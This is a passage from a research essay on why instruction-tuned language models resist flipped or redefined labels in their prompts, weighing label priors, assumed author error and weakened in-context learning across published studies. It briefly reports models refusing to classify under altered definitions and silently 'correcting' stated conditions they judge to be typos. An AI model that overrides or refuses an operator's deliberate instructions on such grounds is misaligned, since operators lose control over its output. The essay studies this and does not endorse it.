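Different tuning data could produce different results. Qwen3-4B's post-training may have included less practice on classification tasks like those in the tests than Flan did. The Qwen result also comes from one pair of models at one size, so we can't generalize from it.

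The prompts were also simple, with two classes, short sentences and twelve demonstrations per task, compared with 32 in most of the PaLM tests. Gao and Gao describe every prompt as a bare list of sentences and labels with no chat template, so their results may not apply to an assistant that receives the demonstrations in a user's message, especially since Liu found that a template could greatly change how readily a model copied labels from its prompt.

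Researchers could test this explanation on Flan, the recipe that prompted it, by measuring *R* and *P* in T5-XL before and after tuning. Longpre and colleagues have released the data and methods, so researchers could also vary the share of training prompts that contain demonstrations. If training on prompts without demonstrations is what strengthens label meanings, *P*/*R* should rise most in the models trained on the largest share of those prompts.

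## Second explanation: the model assumes the labels are meant normally

A tuned model might also resist flipped labels because it treats them as the prompt writer's mistake. People who write to an assistant sometimes misspell names or get dates wrong, and a helpful answer usually works around these mistakes. If training on such requests leads a model to correct demonstrations too, it will treat reversed labels on reviews as errors and give the next review its ordinary label.

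The claim that tuning has this effect on labels is only an inference from how developers train assistants. There is evidence that tuned models repair odd input and often accept an odd rule once it is stated in the prompt, but this evidence doesn't establish that they do either more than their base models.

### Continuing a text and answering a request

The hypothesis can explain why a base model and its tuned version might find the same pattern in a prompt but answer differently. Suppose someone accidentally swaps two columns of a spreadsheet, so that every label is reversed. A base model would continue with another reversed label, whatever the author intended. A model trained to give people the answer they want would have reason to give the ordinary label, because the spreadsheet's owner would want it. Tuning could then produce the PaLM result without making the model rely more on any word's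 usual meaning or damaging its ability to learn.

Flan-PaLM doesn't fit this explanation well. It was tuned on academic tasks, without human feedback, so it had little practice at correcting people's mistakes. It could still have learned that label words in a prompt keep their ordinary meaning, because its training contained hardly any counterexamples. But this possibility is harder to distinguish from a stronger label prior.

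### When a model can state the swapped rule

A researcher might show a chat model sixteen reviews with flipped labels and ask what the label "positive" means in them. The model might correctly answer that it marks the hostile reviews, yet label a favourable review "positive" in a separate run with the same examples.

This model has learned the swapped rule, so weaker learning is an unlikely explanation, but the other two remain possible. The link between "positive" and praise may outweigh the rule when the model chooses a label. Or the model may treat the rule as a correct description of a file whose labels are wrong, and so give the ordinary label as the one the author probably wants.

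A notice that the reversal is deliberate would help to tell these explanations apart. If the model acknowledges the notice and still answers "positive", the reason can't be that it assumes the labels are meant normally.

Chat models may rarely state the swapped rule. In *On the Role of Model Prior in Real-World Inductive Reasoning*, Liu, Yu and He (2024) asked GPT-4o and two other models to describe what distinguishes one group of labelled examples from another, in tasks such as spotting truthful hotel reviews, and measured how well each description classified new items. With the simplest prompting method, GPT-4o's best descriptions averaged 68.6% accuracy across five tasks, whether or not it had seen any examples. Liu and colleagues also report that the models' prior expectations were hard to override with flipped labels. However, their prompts described the task in words, which points towards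 the usual pattern, and they did not test base versions of the models.

### How many flips should outweigh a suspected mistake?

Ignoring a few reversed labels can be perfectly reasonable. Let *q* be the probability, before any demonstrations, that the author intends a swap, and let ε be the share of labels that look wrong under whichever mapping the author is using. This share includes texts the model misreads as well as the author's slips. After *n* demonstrations that all look flipped, Bayes' rule gives the odds of an intended swap over normal use as

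*q*/(1 − *q*) × ((1 − ε)/ε)^*n*.

If one prompt author in a thousand swaps the labels on purpose and 5% of labels look wrong, two flipped demonstrations raise the probability of an intended swap to 27%, and a third raises it to 87%. The table shows how many consistent flips make an intended swap more likely than not.

| Prior chance of an intended swap | 5% of labels look wrong | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
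| 1 in 100 | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 5 | 18 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 5 | 10 | 35 |

A model should therefore ignore one or two flipped labels, but not the 32 in a typical PaLM prompt. If 5% of labels are wrong by mistake, 32 flipped labels in a row would still favor the normal meanings only if the prior probability of a swap were below one in 10⁴⁰. Independent labeling errors can't plausibly explain why a model would resist that many flips.

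An accidental exchange of two columns is a more serious alternative, because it would produce exactly the same demonstrations as a deliberate swap. More demonstrations therefore can't change the odds between them. If one author in a thousand swaps labels on purpose and five in a thousand do so by accident, the probability that a long run of flips is deliberate is about 17%, whether the prompt contains 30 demonstrations or 3,000. A model that answered according to the author's probable wishes would keep using the ordinary labels.

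A statement of intent could change that quickly. If a notice that the labels are swapped is 100 times more likely to appear when the swap is deliberate than when it isn't, the odds move from 5 to 1 against a deliberate swap to 20 to 1 in favour. Other parts of the prompt can make a deliberate swap seem less likely, as the ordinary task instruction above Krishna Kumar's flipped demonstrations may have done.

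### Telling the model that the labels are flipped

Kossen and colleagues ran the most direct test of a notice by putting one of three statements before the flipped demonstrations. In the first, they told the model that negative means positive and positive means negative. In the second, they told it to flip the meaning of all answers, and in the third, to ignore all prior knowledge.

The notices worked best for LLaMA-65B and Falcon-40B on SST-2. The two that mentioned the reversal helped most when there were only a few demonstrations. Performance sometimes dipped after this initial boost, and none of the notices helped when there were many demonstrations. With or without a notice, performance on reversed labels levelled off below performance on normal labels. The notices had surprisingly little effect on LLaMA-2-70B.

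Each explanation can account for part of this. If doubt about the author's intention causes the resistance, a notice should matter less once many flips have made the swap obvious. But a notice and many flips together should then remove the resistance, and they didn't. A lasting pull from the label words would explain the remaining resistance. But if evidence and prior simply add, a notice adds the same amount to the log-odds at every number of demonstrations, so that benefit shouldn't fade. Weaker learning would also explain an early benefit, because the notice states the mapping in words, but not why the benefit disappears while performance is still below normal.

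A simpler cause of the fading may be the notice's position at the start of the prompt. Each added demonstration moved it further from the query, and models tend to favour information close to the query. Kossen and colleagues suggest that the dip could mean the model was forgetting the notice. Repeating the notice just before the query would test this.

The three models named in these results are all base models, so the test doesn't show what tuning changes. It also isn't strong evidence against the idea that chat models assume labels are meant normally, because there is no reason for a model that only continues text to treat a deliberate swap differently from an accidental one. But the test shows that performance with flipped labels can level off for reasons unrelated to an assistant's training, so a similar plateau in a chat model wouldn't by itself be evidence that the model doubts the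 author meant the swap.

### Chat models given an unusual rule

Announcing an odd usage can greatly change how a tuned model responds to it. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to interpret one word as another, such as "letter" as "mouse", and then had it complete a sentence about a cat chasing something small and grey. The redefinition raised the average probability of the substitute word from 0% to 59% across 870 word pairs.

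They also tested a single sentence that used a word in the wrong place, such as "The letter eats crumbs". Without an announced redefinition, the sentence had almost no effect on which word the model chose. After a redefinition in the opposite direction, one such sentence reversed the model's preference.

This is roughly what the calculation above predicts if an announcement makes unusual meanings more plausible. If the prior probability of a deliberate swap is 0.1% and the error rate is 5%, one odd usage raises that probability to only about 2%. If an announcement first raised the prior to 30%, the same usage would raise it to 89%.

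Another result fits this explanation less well. After the model had been told to read "letter" as "mouse", one ordinary sentence about a mouse restored "mouse" as the preferred completion. A reader who thought the author intended the redefinition to hold would be unlikely to abandon it so easily. The model's completions seem to depend on both the rule and nearby usage. Goworek and Dubossarsky tested only one tuned model, so this behavior may be unrelated to tuning.

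The wording of a rule may also affect whether a model treats it as a rule. *When Models Ignore Definitions* (Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, ChatGPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on seven problems that redefined a logic operator or gate. Claude and ChatGPT each got six right and Gemini got five, so all three usually followed the new definition.

Claude accepted a custom operator under which *AB* meant *A* + *B*, while the other two models simplified the expression in the standard way. But when a prompt stated that a NAND gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, Claude rejected the statement and used the standard gate, whereas ChatGPT accepted it. The operator was clearly invented for the exercise, but the NAND statement could be read as a factual error, which a model that repairs mistakes would be expected to correct. However, each case is a single test item,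 and the models responded differently to both.

Models follow new definitions much less when the prompt keeps familiar category names. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) moved every definition in three political-science codebooks to a different label, so the description of a march might appear under "rally". Without demonstrations, Mistral-7B-Instruct followed the moved definitions on 3% to 13% of documents, depending on the codebook, and kept to the original meaning on 21% to 56%. Most of its other answers matched neither mapping. An assistant could treat the moved definitions as a copying error, but it could equally be following the label names and making little use of the definitions.

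Mistral followed the moved definitions much more closely when the demonstrations agreed with them. Mishra and colleagues scored how well answers matched the new mapping, from 0 to 1. Mistral scored about 0.02 when the demonstrations kept their original labels and 0.49 to 0.70 when the labels changed to match the definitions. The category names were the same in both conditions, so their ordinary meanings did not prevent the model from using them differently.

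When a rule and the examples agree, the new labels are less likely to be a mistake. But the model could have produced many of them by copying labels from the examples, without working out whether the prompt's author meant the new definitions. The examples were the training texts most similar to each query. On two of the three datasets, choosing the most common label among them, without a language model, achieved 74% to 93% of the improvement that Mistral gained from normally labelled examples.

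### When a model calls its input a mistake

Reasoning models sometimes explicitly correct the prompt in their intermediate steps. For *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) altered well-known mathematics problems and puzzles so that the familiar solution no longer worked. When one puzzle stated that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem, a reasoning model treated the statement as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi anyway. In another, a model changed "permanently infertile" rabbits into temporarily infertile ones, which restored the usual Fibonacci puzzle. Jang and colleagues call one recurring pattern of this kind "input distrust".

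They also checked whether a model had recognized the altered condition, by having another language model read the first fifteen paragraphs of its reasoning. Among answers that passed this check on modified competition problems, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct was right 59% of the time and the reasoning model QwQ-32B 49%. On a second set of problems, the figures were 56% and 48%. Each figure has a stated uncertainty of 6 to 8 points, so the two models may not really differ. But both often recognized a condition and then gave an answer that ignored it, much like the chat model that states the swapped rule but still uses the labels with their normal meanings.

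Models sometimes correct a prompt without mentioning it in their reasoning. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) describes models judging definitions after researchers had removed an essential part. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 supplied the missing element in its reasoning, then accepted the incomplete definition. In 78 cases, both reasoning models accepted a falsified definition that at least one model without reasoning rejected. A model may likewise restore the expected meaning of flipped labels without mentioning a "typo", so reasoning that lacks such words doesn't show that the model took the labels at face value.

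A model may also refuse to answer when a prompt appears to contain a mistake. In *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 incorrect definitions of "entailment", "neutral" and "contradiction", and it refused to classify the sentence pairs. LLaMA-3, Phi-3 and Mistral-7B answered anyway. If the usual meanings of the label words had simply influenced GPT-4 more strongly, it would have given an ordinary answer, so the refusal suggests that it had detected the conflict. Mohammadi and colleagues attribute this caution to training methods such as RLHF, but GPT-4 differs from the other three models in many ways, and they did not compare it with a version trained without RLHF.

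GPT-4 did answer when they swapped the labels' correct definitions. Its score, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, fell only from 0.83 to an average of 0.74. They conclude that models generally give priority to the definitions in the prompt. But if they scored answers against the true labels, as their description of the measure implies, such a small drop means GPT-4 mostly ignored the swap.

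### Noisy labels and the place of the demonstrations

A model that corrects mistakes in its prompt should also cope better with noisy labels. The Falcon Instruct models' smaller losses with randomized labels fit this prediction, but a stronger reliance on what the labels normally mean, or weaker learning from the examples, would explain them equally well.

Mislabelling one demonstration in ten would be a more specific test. A tuned model that treats odd labels as mistakes should discount the mislabelled demonstrations and still learn from the rest, whereas one that just learns less from demonstrations should make less use of all of them.

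Where the demonstrations appear in a chat could also matter. Flipped examples in a system message, which an application's developer writes, look more like a specification than the same examples in a user's message. If they appear as the assistant's own earlier answers, they look like a convention already in use. If the model relies on assumptions about what the writer meant, it should behave differently in these three cases, even though the label words are the same. Kossen and colleagues used bare text, and Mishra and colleagues placed their retrieved examples in the user's message, so their main results don't settle whether placement matters.

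### Can an assumption about authors be separated from a label prior?

Behaviour alone may never distinguish the two explanations. In the calculation above, a prior chance of one in a thousand that the author intends a swap lowers the log-odds of the flipped answer by 6.9 nats, and a label prior of 6.9 nats would have the same effect. The prior in the *Belief Dynamics* equation could represent either.

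Training experiments have the same ambiguity. Wei, Hou and colleagues found that symbol tuning, which trains a model on demonstrations with arbitrary labels, made instruction-tuned models more likely to follow flipped labels, even though the training data contained none. This training could teach a model that prompt writers use labels however they like, or it could make the model rely less on what words mean.

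A deeper objection is that the model's label prior and its assumption about what the author intends may be the same thing, in which case they can't be measured separately. A model learns what "positive" means from how people use the word, so its label prior already summarizes what authors usually intend.

A prompt can change what is known about its author without changing the label words or the demonstrations. For example, a flipped prompt could begin with a note that the labels were reversed on purpose, or with a note that they were reversed by mistake. Both notes state the same mapping, so a model that is only influenced by a fixed pull from the word "positive" has no reason to answer differently. A model that makes assumptions about what the author wants should give the flipped label after the first note and the ordinary label after the second. Similarly, if the prompt describes the labellers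 as careless, a model that reasons about errors should need more flipped labels before it switches.

Such a test needs a control for models that simply follow instructions poorly. Lim and Lim (2025), in *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, asked 20 instruction-tuned models to answer multiple-choice questions with a specified type of label. Average accuracy was 63% with ordinary numbers but 33% with Roman numerals, although neither type conflicts with the meaning of an answer. A model that ignores a notice about swapped labels may just be bad at following notices about labels. Researchers could check this by using the same wording to announce a mapping for "foo" and "bar".

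A clear difference in the model's behaviour between the two notes would show that it can use information about intention, but doubt about intention might still not explain its behaviour when there is no note. To test that explanation, researchers would need to check whether the note about a deliberate reversal removes the tuned model's extra resistance compared with its base model.

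## Third explanation: the model has lost the ability to learn the mapping

Tuned models might also resist flipped labels because they learn less from demonstrations, whatever the labels are. Falcon-7B-Instruct fits this explanation, since it couldn't learn from examples to tell two writers apart, although its base model could. Flan-PaLM's better average with arbitrary labels is evidence against this explanation. Another way to check whether tuning removed an ability is to retrain a tuned model and see which abilities return.

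### An erased ability and an unused one

Tuning might overwrite the connections that let a model match a new text to earlier examples, so that the model would have to relearn the ability from scratch. The connections might instead survive but go unused because something else determines the answer. Between these two possibilities, the model might still look up the demonstrations but give them less weight, whatever the labels are.

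Weaker learning includes both erasure of the ability to learn the mapping and a general drop in the weight the model gives that ability. If the model fails to use the ability only when the labels are flipped, something specific to flipped labels must be interfering. This suggests that the model is influenced by what the labels mean or assumes they are being used normally.

A poor score on flipped labels can't show which of these has happened, but changing the network directly can help. In two of the three base models that Gao and Gao examined, switching off a group of late attention heads raised the flipped label's margin by 0.4 nats. They did this without training, so whatever produced the increase was already in the network.

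Retraining is harder to interpret because it changes the weights. A quick recovery may mean that training restored access to an old ability, or that the ability is easy to learn. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* includes a task in which the model tracks the parity of a string of 20 zeros and ones, writing "Even" or "Odd" for each digit. With 300 demonstrations in its prompt, Google's Gemma-2 27B struggled to get 2% of the strings right. After fine-tuning on about 100 examples, it got all of them right. This quick improvement doesn't show that the model could already track parity before fine-tuning.

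A proper control would give the same retraining to a model that never had the ability, and compare how long each model took. Such a model is hard to find for an ability as general as learning from demonstrations. The next best option is to leave the behaviour of interest out of the retraining data, so that it can return only by generalisation.

### Fine-tuning on a flipped task

The flipped-label test in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners* doesn't meet that condition, because the researchers fine-tuned Gemma-2 27B on the same task that they tested, the puzzle about a series of steps with "Yes" and "No" swapped. They used up to 150 labelled examples, and either put examples in the prompt, fine-tuned the model on them one at a time, or fine-tuned it on prompts that already contained several.

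With only a few examples, the methods that used demonstrations scored below chance. The model was evidently solving the puzzle and then giving the ordinary answer, so it had understood the input. Adding more demonstrations helped little. Both kinds of fine-tuning helped, but they could succeed by storing the swapped answers in the weights.

In another test, the researchers began every training and test example with a notice that all answers were flipped, and both fine-tuned versions improved clearly. The model could use a reversal stated in words. But it had also practised with that notice, so, as before, the original model might not have responded in the same way.

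### Symbol tuning

Symbol tuning does leave flipped labels out of the training data. Wei, Hou and colleagues trained Flan-PaLM further on prompts with no instructions and with random symbols in place of the labels. They used about 30,000 symbols, including whole numbers, combinations of letters, and words unrelated to the task. Positive text might be labeled "4821" in one prompt and labeled with an irrelevant noun in the next, so the model could find the right answer only by reading the demonstrations.

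The training prompts came from 22 classification datasets and contained between 2 and 10 demonstrations per class. The researchers tested the models on the same 11 unfamiliar datasets as before, which cover subjects such as hate speech, complaints on Twitter and unfair terms of service. Symbol tuning hadn't used these datasets either, and the arbitrary test labels came from a separate pool of about 270,000 symbols.

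They ran the flipped test on the six datasets with two labels. They also swapped the test labels, so a model that follows the demonstrations scores above 50%. The table shows accuracy before and after symbol tuning. Guessing would give 42.4% accuracy in the first three columns of results. The model marked "longer" had more pretraining than the other 62-billion-parameter model.

| Flan-PaLM model | Arbitrary labels, with instruction | Arbitrary labels, no instruction | Normal labels, no instruction | Flipped labels |
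|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 42.4 → 58.2 | 44.2 → 52.8 | 61.6 → 54.3 | 26.5 → 53.0 |
| 62B | 57.0 → 71.4 | 50.5 → 60.3 | 70.0 → 70.8 | 23.8 → 57.5 |
| 62B, longer | 56.3 → 71.8 | 51.0 → 62.1 | 70.3 → 74.5 | 27.3 → 62.3 |
| 540B | 70.7 → 80.0 | 58.1 → 63.6 | 77.4 → 78.8 | 20.7 → 54.7 |

Accuracy on flipped labels rose by 26.5 points at 8B, 33.7 at 62B and 34.0 at 540B, although the training data contained no flipped labels. Gains on arbitrary labels without instructions were much smaller, ranging from 5.5 to 11.1 points.

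The averages after symbol tuning are still close to 50%, and Wei, Hou and colleagues caution that they aren't significantly better than guessing. With 400 test items across the six datasets, each average has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so the 8B model's 53.0% could be chance, though the longer-trained 62B model's 62.3% probably isn't. Even an average near 50% doesn't mean that the models guessed, because on some datasets, including SUBJ, symbol-tuned models followed the flipped labels much more often than not. On others they must have stayed near or below 50%.

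After symbol tuning, the 8B model lost 7.3 points on normal labels without instructions and 6.3 with them. If symbol tuning had only strengthened the effect of demonstrations, accuracy should have risen with both normal and flipped labels. Instead, it fell with normal labels and rose with flipped ones, which suggests that the meaning of the label words lost influence. Wei, Hou and colleagues similarly suggest that the small model had learned to treat every label as arbitrary, even when its meaning would have helped. The larger models show no such loss, so the table alone can't show whether they learned more from the demonstrations or relied less on what the labels mean.

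### Learning new labels without following flipped ones

A better way to separate them is a further experiment in which Wei, Hou and colleagues repeated symbol tuning with one kind of symbol at a time. Each cell gives accuracy with arbitrary labels and no instruction, then accuracy with flipped labels.

| Symbols used in training | 8B | 62B | 62B, longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No symbol tuning | 44.2 / 26.5 | 50.5 / 23.8 | 51.0 / 27.3 |
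| Whole numbers | 53.5 / 33.3 | 52.7 / 30.7 | 58.9 / 32.5 |
| Letter combinations | 54.7 / 34.3 | 59.4 / 33.5 | 60.6 / 33.5 |
| Words | 54.9 / 54.8 | 60.7 / 54.2 | 62.5 / 59.8 |

Models trained on letter combinations learned arbitrary mappings about as well as models trained on words. At 8B, the two versions differed by 0.2 points, far less than the sampling error. With flipped labels, the version trained on words scored 20 points higher.

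If Flan-PaLM resisted flipped labels mainly because it had become bad at learning mappings, any training that improved this skill should have removed most of the resistance. Training with letter combinations as labels improved the skill but left accuracy on flipped labels at about 34%. The large gain came only when training used real words as labels in a way that contradicted or at least ignored their meaning. This is the strongest evidence in the symbol-tuning experiments against weaker learning as the main cause, and it fits either of the other explanations.

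This does not rule out a narrower form of weaker learning. If instruction tuning had damaged only the additional heads that copy word labels, training on letter combinations might not repair them. The arbitrary test labels mixed numbers, letters and words, so an average score could hide continuing trouble with words. Separate scores for unrelated words, such as "table" for praise and "river" for criticism, would show whether the model still has trouble with them.

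Mixing symbol-tuning data with Flan's ordinary instruction data also affected arbitrary and flipped labels differently. About 16% symbol-tuning data was enough to change accuracy with arbitrary labels substantially, and larger shares added little, but accuracy with flipped labels kept rising as the share grew. The ordinary data used label words normally, so it could keep reinforcing their usual meanings even after the model had learned to read arbitrary labels.

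The same pattern appears within a single dataset, SUBJ. Before symbol tuning, Flan-PaLM-540B scored 77% on SUBJ with arbitrary labels and no instruction, so eight demonstrations were enough to teach it the distinction between the two kinds of sentence. But neither it nor any smaller Flan-PaLM model followed flipped labels on SUBJ or any of the other datasets.

### Restored or newly taught?

Wei, Hou and colleagues write that symbol tuning restores an ability that instruction tuning had removed. On average, symbol-tuned models did at least as well on flipped labels as the base PaLM models. But this doesn't prove that they recovered the mechanism the base models used, because symbol tuning might have taught them a new way to reach a similar score.

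The speed of the change somewhat favours recovery. Most of the improvement with arbitrary labels came within 1,000 to 2,000 training steps, compared with 40,000 steps of instruction tuning for the 8B and 62B models. But 1,000 steps still covered at least 32,000 sequences, and the parity example shows that a model can acquire a skill from very little data. The step-by-step results also leave out flipped labels, so they don't show how quickly performance with those labels improved.

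In one control, Flan-PaLM trained for the same number of extra steps on its original instruction data, and its accuracy on flipped labels stayed between 19% and 27%. In another, each demonstration had a random symbol as its label, so the prompt contained no consistent mapping, and the model didn't get better at using demonstrations. The gain therefore required practice at learning mappings, since extra training and familiarity with strange labels were not enough to produce it.

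In the first control, accuracy with arbitrary labels rose slightly during the extra steps, by 1 to 4 points without instructions. If instruction-tuning data steadily reduced the model's ability to learn from demonstrations, more of it should have lowered accuracy. However, most of the loss could have happened earlier, during the original instruction tuning.

The study lacks a base PaLM model with the same symbol tuning. If the base model learned to follow flipped labels as quickly and as well as Flan-PaLM, Flan-PaLM's gain would look like ordinary learning. If Flan-PaLM improved faster than the base model, that would suggest it still had the ability and symbol tuning brought it out. *Investigating the Effectiveness of HyperTuning via Gisting* (2024) shows that symbol tuning a base model for such a comparison is practical. It applied symbol tuning to Llama-2 models with no earlier training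 on instruction data and tested them on the same eleven datasets with arbitrary labels. Repeating this with an instruction-tuned Llama-2 and adding flipped labels would complete the comparison.

Krishna Kumar takes the need for methods such as symbol tuning as a sign that demonstrations alone can't overcome label meanings. That doesn't follow, because retraining could succeed whether or not a longer or clearer prompt would have worked.

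### Recognising an answer and giving it

*Symbol tuning* measures only the label a model gives. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) also measures whether the model can tell which answer its prompt calls for. It calls a failure "can't" if the model can't identify the requested answer, and "won't" if the model identifies that answer but gives another.

Their questions concerned values. Each described an everyday decision, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it open, and offered two reasonable options that expressed opposite sides of one of six cultural dimensions. The researchers trained twelve copies of a model, one towards each side of each dimension, on 1,417 questions in total. They then tested the copies on 1,536 other questions, more than half of them about work and family, two subjects they had excluded from training.

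They asked each test question in three ways. First, they gave the model no guidance and recorded how often it chose the side it had learned to favour. To measure steerability, they described one side's principle and told the model to answer by it, even if the model would recommend otherwise. To measure recognition, they gave the same description and asked the model which option expressed it. A question counted as steerable or recognised only if the model answered correctly for both sides' principles.

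The table gives the averages for Llama-3.1 with supervised fine-tuning. The last column comes from a second round of training, in which the copies practised only the recognition questions, for both sides.

| | Before training | After one-sided training | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side without guidance | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Recognises both sides' answers | 76% | 11% | 94% |
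| Follows both sides when told to | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |

After one-sided training, the copies almost never followed instructions to take the other side. They still recognised both answers on 11% of questions, so about nine in ten failures to follow the instruction coincided with a failure to recognise both answers. Training on recognition alone then raised steerability above its original level, though most copies kept the side they had learned to favour.

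Several of the results suggest that the copies did not lose their knowledge of the other side and then regain it. The trained copies passed the recognition test on 11% of questions, while random guessing would pass about 25%, since a model has to be right twice. To do worse than guessing, the copies must often have given the same option whichever side the question described. When steering failed, they also chose the trained side's option regardless of the instruction. Their low recognition scores may reflect the same habit, and a copy could have represented the correct match internally without choosing it.

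A model can also follow both sides without recognising them, at least by this measure of recognition. Before training, Llama-3.1 followed both sides on 88% of questions but recognised them on only 76%. So it followed both sides without recognising them on at least 12% of questions, or about half of its recognition failures.

The model's answers in its own words are the clearest evidence that the ability survived. Another language model rated these answers on a seven-point scale, where 4 was neutral and 7 was fully in line with the instruction. When the instruction was to take the side that training had opposed, the average rating fell from 6.28 to 5.12. At an earlier checkpoint the average was 4.89, still above neutral, so the model could argue for the instructed side even though the same copies passed the multiple-choice steering test on only 0.7% of questions.

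The retraining result has limits too. The recognition and steering prompts share most of their wording, as Dierking and colleagues point out, so practice on one may transfer directly to the other. On both kinds of prompt, a model does better if it changes its answer when the description changes, and the retraining may have taught that. The recovered copies did better than the original model, so at least some of the improvement was new learning. The researchers retrained only copies that had already lost steerability, so we don't know how fast an undamaged model would have improved.

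The scoring adds some uncertainty because it compared only the probabilities of the two answer letters. After recognition training, seven of the twelve copies put less than 20% of their total probability on those letters. Steerability still averaged 95% in the five copies that put at least half there, so the recovery doesn't depend on those seven. But each setting had only one training run.

A smaller experiment with questions from Pew opinion surveys weakens the link between steerability and recognition. The two sides in this experiment were the majority views of opposed groups. On political questions, one-sided training lowered steerability from 46% to 31% but raised recognition from 13% to 33%, so a loss of recognition can't explain why these copies became less steerable. Recognition training still helped afterwards, raising both measures to about 65%.

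A strong default doesn't by itself remove the ability to follow an instruction. Training GPT-4.1 mini with DPO made it almost always default to the trained side, at every strength of training. Recognition and steerability both stayed above 80% at the weakest setting but fell below 25% at the strongest.

### Why value questions are only an analogy for labels

A steering prompt in this experiment gives the model the principle to apply in words, while flipped demonstrations require it to infer the rule from examples. A model could lose the ability to infer rules from examples and still follow a principle given in words, or the reverse.

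The options also keep their usual meanings. An answer that favours a detailed itinerary expresses a preference for planning, whereas a flipped label requires the model to call praise "negative". The closest equivalent of testing recognition would be to show the model reviews with flipped labels and ask which label goes with praise.

The training also differed from ordinary instruction tuning. Each copy received well over a thousand updates that all favoured one side of one dimension. Instruction tuning covers many tasks, and within a sentiment task "positive" is right for some texts and wrong for others, so the model learns to match labels to meanings rather than always prefer one answer. GPT-4.1 mini was also already a chat model when the experiment began, so its results concern further training of an assistant, not the step from a base model to a tuned one.

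The experiment's design is still useful. Researchers could use arbitrary labels to train a tuned model only to report the mapping in its demonstrations, then test whether it follows flipped labels. If the model got better at reporting the mapping but no better at following it, that would be evidence that it had learned the reversed mapping but wasn't using it.

### Weighing a loss against better learning of arbitrary labels

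If instruction tuning had erased the ability to learn mappings, Flan-PaLM could not have done better than PaLM with "foo" and "bar" as labels. A partial loss is harder to exclude, because a tuned model may also read texts more accurately, which can raise its score even if it learns the mapping less often. Suppose a base model learns the mapping in 80% of prompts, guesses between the two labels in the rest, and reads 80% of texts correctly. It scores 74%. A tuned model that learns the mapping in only 60% of prompts but reads 95% of texts correctly scores 77%.

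This explanation is most plausible for small models. With arbitrary labels, Flan-PaLM-8B did barely better than guessing on the eleven unfamiliar datasets. On the six datasets with flipped labels, it scored 26.5%, compared with 76% (without instructions) and 80% (with instructions) when the labels were normal. By the formula from the PaLM section, it followed the flipped labels on only about 5% to 11% of queries. A model that learned almost nothing from eight demonstrations would behave much like this, even if it attached no stronger meanings to the labels and didn't doubt the author.

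Symbol tuning's other results suggest that small models had the most room to improve at learning from examples. Although the training data contained only language tasks, the 8B model improved by 18.2 points at inferring rules that transform lists of numbers, compared with 3.6 points for the 540B model. But without base PaLM's scores on these tests, we can't tell whether instruction tuning had weakened the small model's ability to learn from examples or whether that ability had always been weak.

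A general loss of the ability to learn mappings doesn't explain the resistance well in larger models. Flan-PaLM-540B could learn the SUBJ distinction from arbitrary labels, and Falcon-40B-Instruct could learn the two writers' styles, yet both resisted flipped labels. In the smaller Qwen3-4B, the attention heads that look up labels contributed about as much after tuning as before when the labels were symbols. Weaker learning may therefore account for much of the resistance in some models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, while larger models mostly keep the ability to learn a mapping but fail to use it when the labels are familiar words with their meanings reversed.

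## What this means for steering assistants through context

An operator is a company or developer that builds a product on a language model and writes the model's instructions. Few operators want to have it swap the labels "positive" and "negative". They are more likely to want an assistant that uses "customer" only for people with a signed contract, files complaints under the company's own codes, or answers a survey as a member of a small religious community would.

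These requests conflict with a model's training to different degrees. Company codes such as "C17" are arbitrary labels, and the larger tuned models mostly kept the ability to learn those. A narrow definition of "customer" is closer to a flipped label, because the model has to stop using a familiar word for some of the people it normally describes. The survey answers require the model to give a high probability to an opinion that few people hold. They don't redefine any word, so if tuning makes this harder, stronger label meanings can't be the whole reason.

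A flipped-label score is therefore weak evidence about how an assistant will handle the survey or the codes. Operators need tests in which the prompt gives information about a particular person, group or scheme, and the model has to change its answers to fit.

### Drawing out a skill and changing a behaviour

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) introduces Spectrum Suite, a collection of such tests with more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources. In many tasks, a model must predict one person's answers from their earlier ones, such as survey opinions, film ratings or judgments of whether a comment is hateful. In others, it must continue a series of draws from an unknown distribution.

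They use the term "in-context steerability" for the ability to override prior expectations with new information in the prompt. They distinguish it from using demonstrations to draw out a skill the model already has, such as answering exam questions. To compare the two, they also ran eight standard capability tests in the same format.

The models were the base and instruct versions of Gemma-3-12B, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each prompt contained a task description and as many examples as fit in 1,024 tokens, and the researchers averaged the score over every number of examples, starting from one. They tried three prompt formats with each instruct model and kept the best result, so an unsuitable chat template is unlikely to explain any drop in their scores.

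The table counts statistically significant changes in accuracy from the base model to the instruct model. In each row, the published counts add up to one fewer than the total.

| Tests | Comparisons | Instruct worse | No clear difference | Instruct better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering tasks | 76 | 35 | 33 | 7 |
| Capability tasks | 24 | 2 | 13 | 8 |

Tuning lowered accuracy in 35 of the 76 steering comparisons (46%) and in 8% of the capability comparisons. Chance alone would produce about two significant results in each direction among the 76, so it can't explain the 35 losses. Two of the seven gains were on predicting which chatbot reply a user preferred, which is close to what preference training teaches.

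None of these tasks flips a label. When the model predicts one rater's judgments, "hateful" still marks hateful comments, but the rater may have an unusual threshold for what counts. Spectrum Suite is therefore more useful than the flipped-label tests for predicting how a model will handle an operator's narrow definition of a word, but less useful for predicting how it will handle a complete reversal.

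### Wrong answers and overconfident answers

The counts don't show how large the losses were, but Sorensen and colleagues give the scores for five multiple-choice tasks. The table shows the average scores for the base model, the instruct model and a model trained with their own method, Spectrum Tuning. Loss is the negative log-probability of the correct answer in nats, so lower is better.

| Model | Accuracy: base / instruct / Spectrum | Loss: base / instruct / Spectrum |
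|---|---|---|
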